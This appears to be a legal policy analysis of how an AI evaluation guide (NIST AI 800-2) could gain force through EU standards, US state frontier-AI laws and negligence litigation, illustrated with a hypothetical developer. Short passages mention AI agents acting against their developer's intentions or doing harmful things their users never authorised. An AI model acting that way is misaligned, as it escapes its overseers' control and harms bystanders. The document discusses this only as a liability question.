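Many people object to giving standards this much legal weight because committees are slow and companies have a lot of influence over them. A method for testing AI models could be out of date before a committee finished voting on it. Standards for the AI Act have already been late. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed the deadline. The EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

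The complaint about corporate influence is also serious. Developers have an interest in tests that their models will pass, and large companies can pay specialists to attend the years of meetings needed to draft a standard. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in January 2025 that companies and consultants dominated the work on AI standards.

Defenders of the system reply that companies have much of the necessary expertise and that the Commission has the final say. EU officials attend JTC 21's meetings but do not draft the standards, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not reflect the Act. This power is a safeguard against standards that ignore the law, but it works less well against undemanding ones, because rejecting them would leave developers with no standard and cause more delay.

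Independent experts finished the code in about ten months, which shows that a quicker process is possible. The code also adapts more easily, since the meaning of "state of the art" can change without a new vote. But this flexibility leaves developers less certain about what they have to do, and developers still influence the result, because the code defines best practice by what they accept.

AI safety institutes could counter some of this influence by sending specialists to the committees, since their staff know how to test advanced models and have no product to sell. Small institutes such as Japan's may not have enough people to do this, however, because anyone who spends three years on a standard has less time to test models.

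## US state laws that refer to outside standards

A US state legislature can give an outside text legal weight without waiting for a standards committee. It can require a developer to explain how it uses such texts, protect a developer that follows one, or have an auditor check a developer's work against one. California, New York, Texas and Illinois have each used at least one of these methods. None of their laws requires a developer to follow AI 800-2, but under California's law a developer can bind itself to the guide by publicly promising to follow it.

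### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

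A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model will give expert-level help with a chemical weapon and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. The first is the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

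This clause requires a developer only to describe its approach, so a developer could comply by writing that it had reviewed the international standards and adopted none of them.

It is also doubtful that the clause covers AI 800-2. SB 53 does not define "national standards". NIST's role as the national standards agency favours including its guides, but AI 800-2 is a draft that offers advice. "Industry-consensus best practices" is also a poor fit, because NIST asked companies for comments but did not need their agreement. The legislature referred to federal "guidance documents" elsewhere in SB 53, so it could have used that term here if it had wanted developers to discuss every federal guide. A similar objection applies to the Network's best-practice document, which reflects a consensus among governments rather than industry.

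### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

The commitments a developer chooses to put in its framework matter more than the standards clause. If it promises to calculate confidence intervals as AI 800-2 recommends, its duty to comply with the framework makes that promise enforceable. If a large developer breaks the promise, California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The state does not have to show that anyone was harmed or relied on the promise. The same promise in one of Britain's memoranda would have no legal effect.

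SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover the duty to comply with the framework, so a developer that forgot to run a promised test has still violated it.

The state might learn about the missing test from an employee. The act protects staff responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report their employer to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has violated the act. They can also sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm.

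Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. A company might write "we use rigorous methods", which could mean almost anything, instead of "we run each test five times", which is easy to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. It defends the general approach, which lets companies design their own risk management and gives government the means to verify their claims. Detailed frameworks are important to that defence because officials cannot verify a claim that has no definite meaning.

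A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. A company whose model scored 66 per cent could raise its threshold from 65 to 70, release the model, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. The Attorney General might argue that the company still had to comply with the version that was public on the day of release, but the statute does not clearly settle the point.

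The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large", whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3 per cent of turnover. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but the penalty section names only large ones.

SB 53 gives federal guidance a stronger role in incident reporting. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office can designate a federal guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal document, failing to meet that document's standards violates state law. This could make the exact text of a voluntary federal document binding on that developer. AI 800-2 does not cover incident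 reporting. The October 2026 practices for handling AI agent incidents are closer in subject, but they would qualify only if they contained reporting standards at least as strict as California's.

### Larkfield's published framework

In this example, Larkfield is a large frontier developer whose framework includes the policy of adding stronger safeguards at 65 per cent. It publishes the score of 62 per cent without an interval and releases the model. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessment and its results before or at release, and Larkfield could argue that one line is a summary. The act encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but does not require them. The bare score is probably lawful, although the Attorney General could object that one line gives too little detail about the assessment.

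The wording of the framework could change that:

| What the framework promises | What Larkfield did | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards if the score reaches 65 per cent | Scored 62 | No breach |
| Safeguards if the upper end of the 95 per cent interval reaches 65 | Scored 62, with an interval of about 55 to 69 | Breach of the framework |
| Intervals calculated as in the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2 | Reported no interval | Breach of the framework |
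| "We consider NIST guidance" | Considered it and reported no interval | Probably no breach |
| Safeguards if any test reaches 65 | Hid a second test that scored 70 | Breach of the framework, and probably a misleading statement |

In the last case, the Attorney General could seek up to $2 million if the court counted two violations. Larkfield might gain more than that by launching a month early. The lawsuit would also reveal the hidden test, which might worry the company more than the penalty.

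### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's SB 53 in many respects. The clause on outside standards appears to follow California's, so the status of AI 800-2 is similarly doubtful under the New York act.

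Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's Attorney General can seek these penalties, but private individuals cannot sue under the act.

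The most important difference for evaluation guidance is that New York has given an agency power to make rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this power belongs to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's authority broad and points to its experience regulating cybersecurity. The office might therefore be able to specify what an adequate description of a test must contain, and it could borrow from AI 800-2. For example, a rule could require developers to report error bars, which NIST can only recommend. Such a rule would have to fit within the statute, and developers could challenge it in court.

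### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from some liability if it has followed a named standard. States already use safe harbours for cybersecurity. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of the recognised frameworks the law lists, which include NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-171. When NIST revises one of these, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

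Texas has applied the idea to AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risks. The profile, from 2024, applies NIST's risk management framework to generative AI. The protection is slightly odd because these violations depend on the company's intent, which it rarely needs an internal review to discover.

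AI 800-2 does not fit the Texas wording well. It explains how to run and report benchmarks, while a risk management framework covers how an organisation identifies and handles risks in general. Following AI 800-2 could still help a company show that it had carried out the measurement parts of the profile. The act also protects a company that discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming. It doesn't specify a test method, so a developer that found the problem with a careless test would have the same defence as one that followed AI 800-2.

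The protection matters less because the Texas Attorney General, who alone can enforce the act, must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. If the company does not, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 contained a similar defence. The act covered AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. A developer could defend itself if it found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. It then appears to have replaced the act with SB 26-189, a 2026 bill whose narrower rules on automated decisions start in January 2027 and omit the defence. If so, no company was ever able to use the defence.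 Neither version was likely to cover an evaluation guide such as AI 800-2 by itself.

California considered a much stronger safe harbour. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms from a model certified by a designated private organisation (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. It would also have left injured people without compensation from the developer if the certifier had used a poor test, a serious drawback while AI evaluation is still immature. The legislature dropped the immunity before passing the bill.

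### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. It contains nearly the same framework duty as SB 53, including the clause on standards and best practices, so the same doubts about AI 800-2 apply. The framework duty and the annual audits both begin on 1 January 2028.

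The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure, including the duty to follow its own framework. If Larkfield promised in its framework to report the intervals that AI 800-2 recommends, the auditor would have to look for them. If the framework did not mention uncertainty, Larkfield would not deviate from it by reporting a score without an interval.

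The act requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This wording concerns how to conduct an audit, such as how to gather evidence and document conclusions, so it probably does not cover a guide to testing models like AI 800-2. An auditor could still use AI 800-2 to judge whether the developer had carried out a promised "rigorous evaluation".

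The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, though the developer can impose security rules such as a ban on copying. The auditor's report must cover any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The redactions could therefore remove the information the enforcer most needs.

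The Illinois General Assembly also tried to keep auditors independent. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so the auditor is under pressure to please the developer, as accountants who audit companies' finances have long been with their clients.

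Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois goes further than California in accepting federal substitutes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that have equivalent requirements for incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits. AI 800-2 contains none of these requirements, so Illinois could not sensibly designate it.

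### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, though SB 53 does not require developers to hire one.

SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status for auditors called "independent verification organization". The state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. When writing them, it must "identify and consider" standards, guidelines and best practices from government agencies, among other sources. That wording covers AI 800-2 and the guides from Japan's institute. However, the duty to consider them falls on the agency, which may decide to use none of them.

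An applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and these must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards. If the agency adopted parts of AI 800-2 as criteria, an auditor that ignored them could lose its status. The developer would not be penalised, because SB 813 does not require anyone to undergo an audit, and it does not create liability solely for failing to follow one of its standards. In lawsuits over harm, however, the act gives completed audits some weight as evidence, alongside the rest of the case.

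The other law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Each auditor must give the agency a written operating procedure that refers to any standards it applies, and the act lists NIST as one possible publisher of such standards.

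AB 1405 also requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system", to the extent that these exist. AI 800-2 is not obviously a "standard", and as a draft it may not yet be "widely recognized". The case for treating it as one of these standards would be much stronger if NIST finalised it and most auditors adopted it. An auditor that broke the rule could lose its registration, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and the agency could refer the auditor to the Attorney General.

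A registered auditor's report to the developer must also describe important gaps in the evidence. If Larkfield had not supplied its test records, an auditor hired to check the tests could not repeat the figure of 62 per cent without saying so.

| Law | Does an institute's evaluation guide fall within its wording? | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Doubtful as a national standard; yes if the developer's framework adopts it | Large frontier developer |
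| New York RAISE Act | Doubtful, but a state rule might adopt parts of it | Large frontier developer |
| Texas AI act | Not by itself; it can support compliance with a risk framework | Company seeking the defence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Doubtful as a standard; yes if the developer's framework adopts it | Large frontier developer and its auditor |
| California SB 813 | Yes, as a guideline the state must consider | State agency |
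| California AB 1405 | Possibly, once it is widely recognised | Registered auditor |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

By December 2026 only the Texas act and SB 53 had been in force long enough for anyone to enforce them against a developer. In an early public dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as having "High" cyber capability. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

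OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to act independently for long periods. The accusation came from an outside group, and only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But the dispute shows how a lawyer would fight such a case, since both sides accepted that the framework contained a commitment and disagreed about what triggered it.

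### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could override many of these state duties, because under the US Constitution valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but similar proposals soon followed.

President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) treats the two events as part of a growing conflict between state and federal regulation. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Department of Commerce to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. Skadden's *Illinois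 Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois passed its act despite strong opposition from the administration.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, much as Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Justice Department would need to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution. It could argue that California is regulating business across the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California restrict sales of pork from other states based on how farmers had kept the pigs.

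Developers might have a stronger challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report their policies on subjects such as hate speech. A framework that includes a company's opinions about future risks is somewhat like those reports. The state could much more easily defend a requirement to disclose test scores, because a test score is a fact about a product.

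At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to displace these state acts, and House Republicans had until 3 January 2027 to pass their AI package before that Congress ended. A federal law could displace the state acts and still keep outside audits. DLA Piper reports that the June discussion draft would have overridden many state AI laws and had the federal government license verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. If the federal licensing rules required these auditors to use evaluation guidance, the guidance could gain more force than it has under the state laws.

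Even without action by Congress, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Larkfield's access agreement with the US centre required both sides to keep the centre's 70 per cent result secret, Larkfield could argue that it did not have to include that result in its Californian report.

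## The guidance as evidence in negligence and deception cases

Only an attorney general can enforce most of the state laws on frontier developers, so a person injured with a model's help cannot sue under them. That person can still sue the developer for negligence, which is court-made law and needs no new statute. AI 800-2 could then serve as evidence of how a careful developer would have tested the model, though a jury would be free to reject it. If a developer falsely claims in public to follow the guidance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also treat that claim as deceptive.

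The Trump administration has made these old claims more important by preferring lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for the creators of AI to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But few precedents address how careful AI developers have to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Courts will need other evidence, and the institutes' guides are among the few public documents on the subject.

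### What the injured person has to prove

Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, listed the usual elements of negligence at a panel in Washington that Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported. The injured person has to prove:

- a duty of care
- a failure to take reasonable precautions, which lawyers call breach
- a legally recognised injury
- a causal connection between the breach and the injury

Guidance matters mostly for breach. The court compares what the defendant did with the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable person or firm in the defendant's position would have done. An expert witness could tell the jury that a reasonable developer reports uncertainty and cite AI 800-2 in support.

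The guidance is less useful for establishing a duty of care. American courts generally recognise a duty when a company's conduct creates a risk of physical injury, and a foreseeable crime by someone else does not always remove it. They are much more reluctant to recognise one when the only loss is financial. A shop that loses a day's sales because an AI agent crashed its website might therefore have no negligence claim, however badly the developer tested the agent. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

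### Why breaking a statute is different

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man had driven a buggy at night without the lights that a New York statute required. The trial judge told the jurors they could decide whether this was careless. New York's highest court held that the instruction was wrong because breaking the statute without an excuse was negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. The legislature has already decided what care requires, so the jury decides only whether the defendant broke the rule and whether that caused the injury.

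The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, limits negligence per se to statutes designed to protect people like the victim from the kind of accident that happened. Some states give a violation of such a statute less weight. In California, for example, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

AI 800-2 cannot settle whether a developer breached its duty of care, because NIST has no power to make rules for developers. If it could, NIST would in practice be regulating them through the courts.

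A developer's published framework might change this in California. If the framework promises intervals calculated as AI 800-2 recommends, leaving them out violates SB 53. An injured person could argue that the violation triggers the presumption of negligence. The developer would reply that the legislature let only the Attorney General enforce the law and did not mean to set a standard for private lawsuits. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

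### Customs and voluntary standards

A court may find a company negligent even if the company shows that its competitors did the same thing. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

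Under the Restatement, following a custom is evidence that the defendant was careful, and departing from one in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. The Restatement also treats compliance with a statute as inconclusive, since a statute may set only a minimum.

A guide such as AI 800-2 records what NIST recommends rather than what developers do, so it is not a custom. It can still be useful evidence if the custom is poor. If most developers left out error bars, Larkfield could say it had followed normal practice. The injured person could answer that NIST had publicly explained how to do better at little cost, and that the industry, like the tug owners without radios, had failed to take an available precaution.

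Courts usually admit voluntary safety codes as evidence in negligence cases. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider construction safety codes that did not have the force of law, alongside expert testimony. But in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a strict product liability case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a ruling that kept a scaffold maker from telling the jury that its product met industry standards. Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the maker was careful, so a court can admit a standard in a negligence claim and exclude it in a strict liability claim about the same accident.

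Data-breach cases are a closer comparison to AI, but they seldom reach trial. Complaints often accuse companies of ignoring NIST's security guides, and most of the cases end in dismissal or settlement before a judge has to decide how much weight the guides deserve. Three appeals court decisions on guidance from other federal bodies come nearest:

| Case | Guidance | How the court used it |
|---|---|---|
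| *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012) | Bank regulators' 2005 guide to online authentication | As part of the background when it found a bank's security commercially unreasonable |
| *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) | The same guide | To support a finding that another bank's security was reasonable |
| *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) | The FTC's 2007 guide to data security | To reject a hotel company's argument that it had no fair notice of what the law might require |

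The two banking cases applied a commercial statute, and *Wyndham* applied the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices, so none of these was a negligence case. The courts' reasoning would still transfer fairly easily to negligence claims, because all three had to decide what reasonable security meant. *Wyndham* is especially useful for citing AI 800-2, because the court thought it relevant that the FTC's guide had warned against many of the disputed practices, even though the guide did not require any particular practice.

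Congress has barred anyone from using NIST's reports on building collapses as evidence in a lawsuit for damages (15 U.S.C. § 281a). No similar rule covers NIST's AI guidance.

### The Hand formula

Hand returned to the problem in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He proposed that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is better understood as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

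Suppose Larkfield could have paid $200,000 for an uplift study to measure how much its model helped novices. The study would have lowered the chance of a $500 million loss by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. The expected benefit is 0.001 × $500 million = $500,000, two and a half times the cost, so omitting the study was negligent. The study would have been worth running if it lowered the chance of the loss by anything more than 0.04 percentage points ($200,000/$500 million).

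The result depends heavily on the 0.1, which nobody can measure directly. A study makes a model safer only if it reveals the danger, the developer responds, and the response works. The figure would be 0.1 if the study had a 50 per cent chance of leading Larkfield to add safeguards to a dangerous model, and the safeguards had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the disaster (0.5 per cent × 0.5 × 0.4). An expert who thought each of these chances was half as large would get 0.025 points and conclude that the study was not worth its cost.

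The burden, B, is also larger than the price of the test. Suppose the study had a 20 per cent chance, counting false alarms, of leading Larkfield to add safeguards that cost $2 million. That would add $400,000 to the expected burden, bringing it to $600,000, and omitting the study would no longer be negligent under the formula. Larkfield's lawyers would also count the model's value to chemists who could not use it during the delay.

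The Hand formula ignores the fact that Larkfield's customers gain from an early release while strangers bear much of the risk. It treats a dollar saved by Larkfield as equal to a dollar lost by someone in hospital, which many people would reject. It also assumes that lives and injuries have a price. A company with $100 million in assets cannot pay a $500 million judgment, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to spend on testing than the formula implies. The panel that Keith reported on discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, which would partly address this last problem.

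In practice, judges ask jurors whether the defendant acted reasonably and rarely ask them to calculate anything. The Restatement lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in that judgment. The formula is most persuasive when one side of it is very small. Larkfield could have calculated its error bar in a few minutes, so even a slight benefit would have justified the effort.

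### Larkfield's defence to a negligence claim

Suppose a man uses Larkfield's model to make a chemical weapon and physically injures a group of commuters with it. The commuters sue Larkfield, which had released the model without stronger safeguards based on a bare score of 62 per cent, and they cite AI 800-2 as evidence of breach. Larkfield would find it hard to call the misuse unforeseeable because it had run a chemical weapons benchmark.

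Larkfield would first object that AI 800-2 is only a draft. This should reduce its weight as evidence but probably would not keep it out. A judge in an American federal court can exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors might mistake a NIST draft for a federal rule, but the judge could tell them it is not. An expert can also normally rely on unfinished material if other experts in the field would reasonably use it. The draft's date matters more than its status, because if Larkfield released the model before NIST published the draft in January 2026, the draft would be weak evidence of what a reasonable developer knew at the time.

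Larkfield would do better to argue that experts disagree about the method, though this works for only some of the draft's practices. The draft does not require repeated runs, although the Princeton researchers think it should. If the commuters complained that Larkfield ran each question once, Larkfield could cite the draft in its defence. Their complaint about the missing interval is much stronger, because NIST and the Princeton team agree that an interval should be reported, and the EU code of practice also calls for measures of statistical significance.

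Larkfield's own policy would also be evidence. Courts usually let a jury see a company's internal safety rules but do not treat a breach of them as conclusive, partly to avoid punishing companies for setting themselves high standards. Larkfield's policy called for safeguards at 65 per cent without mentioning uncertainty, so Larkfield followed its wording. The commuters could still argue that Larkfield was careless to adopt a policy that treated a rough estimate as exact.

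Causation is probably Larkfield's best defence. The commuters must show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. An error bar would have shown Larkfield that its threshold lay within the range of about 55 to 69. But Larkfield could argue that it would have released the model anyway, and that the attacker would have defeated the safeguards or used another model.

The uplift study raises the same difficulty, even though it was justified under the formula. It would have lowered the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, preventing one disaster in five, so the chance that it would have saved the commuters is only 20 per cent. They need to show a chance of more than 50 per cent. Larkfield could therefore owe them nothing even if it was negligent to skip the study. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but they have mostly confined that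 rule to medical cases.

The result would differ if Larkfield had hidden a second test in which the model scored 70. Larkfield's own policy would then have required safeguards, so the commuters would have to prove only that the safeguards would have worked. They might also seek punitive damages, which courts award for conduct much worse than carelessness.

Following AI 800-2 would not have guaranteed that Larkfield escaped liability. If Larkfield had run each question five times and reported an interval of 57 to 67, it could have shown that it tested the model with some care. The commuters would reply that a reasonable developer would have gone beyond benchmarks and also tried red teaming or an uplift study, neither of which AI 800-2 covers. Only a statutory safe harbour could make compliance with a named guide a firm defence.

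### English law

English courts weigh much the same considerations, though a judge nearly always decides negligence cases without a jury. Breaking a statute has less effect than in the United States, because it is not automatically negligence and supports a separate claim only if Parliament intended to allow one.

Under section 38 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, breaking a rule of the Highway Code does not by itself make a driver liable, but either side may rely on the breach in court. A one-sentence provision in an AI bill could give the AI Security Institute's guides the same status. Without such a provision, a judge could still consider them as part of the expert evidence.

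English law may give somewhat better protection to defendants who follow official guidance. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), textile workers had lost some of their hearing in factories where the noise was below the limit in a 1972 government code. The Supreme Court held, by three to two, that their employers had generally been entitled to rely on the code for many years. However, English judges expect more of an employer that knows more than average about a risk. A leading AI developer often knows more about its models than any institute does, so official guidance might protect it less than it protected a small factory.

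### Lawsuits over AI models

Courts have begun to hear negligence claims against AI developers, though none appears to have ruled on the use of an AI safety institute's guide. Ramakrishnan cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue, including negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how careful the company should have been.

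*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, is closer to a dispute about evaluation. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to release it before a competitor's product. They also criticise the company for testing how the model answered single prompts when their son had long conversations with it. OpenAI denies responsibility. AI 800-2 would be weak evidence because NIST published it well after the events, but future plaintiffs could use a guide to support the same argument about testing methods.

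In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman is suing over sexualised images that a chatbot made of her from photographs. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she pleads negligence, deceptive business practices and several kinds of product liability together. Plaintiffs often combine claims because a fact that doesn't help one claim may prove another.

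Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, developers can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the AI did not cause the injury. Evaluation guidance therefore remains useful as evidence in California.

### Is negligence the right test?

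Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability. He thinks a flexible standard suits models that do many different things, and that it takes better account of the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. Under his proposed "malfunction doctrine", if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or intentional wrong, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Guidance might then be more useful to the developer, as evidence that it had been careful.

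The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks proving negligence is an impossible burden because a few laboratories control the evidence. It wants strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. "Impossible" is too strong. An American plaintiff whose case survives the first motions can usually demand the developer's test records, though there will be none for tests the developer never ran.

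Hawthorne (2026) raises another problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. Leaders of AI companies have said that even the best safeguards may not stop an agent from doing something its user did not authorise. If so, a developer could take every reasonable precaution and owe nothing in negligence when its agent harms a stranger. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who supports strict liability, similarly warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, with nobody liable.

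Supporters of liability expect it to encourage testing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes it as a direct financial incentive to look for risks before release. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will instead avoid investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Larkfield's benchmark, for example, helped the commuters prove that the misuse was foreseeable, and a second test scoring 70 would have made their case far stronger, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against running it. A court can find that a reasonable developer would have run the test, but, as with the uplift study, the injured person may then be unable to prove causation. Guidance that clearly calls for a test would at least make skipping it harder to defend.

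### Bills that would change the standard

Several proposals in Congress would change what an injured person must prove, and therefore how evaluation guidance is used. None appears to have become law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage | When a developer would be liable | Likely use of evaluation guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, or strict liability | Evidence of what the developer could have found and warned about |
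| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Evidence of reasonable care in negligence claims |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Failure to use reasonable safeguards against hacking by an agent | Evidence of what was reasonable, and of what testing would have revealed |
| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Harm by a developer's AI agents, even if the developer took reasonable care | Little use as evidence of fault |

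The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in draft on 7 October, would be the biggest change. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If reasonable care is no defence, Larkfield's liability would not depend on whether it followed AI 800-2 when it tested an agent. Larkfield would still have a financial reason to test carefully, because it would have to pay for any harm the agent caused, but it could choose its own method.

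The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would instead make guidance more important. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to use reasonable safeguards. A published method that would have uncovered those abilities is good evidence that the developer had reason to know. In October, the NSA, CISA and CAISSI published practices for handling agent incidents that would help a court decide which safeguards were reasonable.

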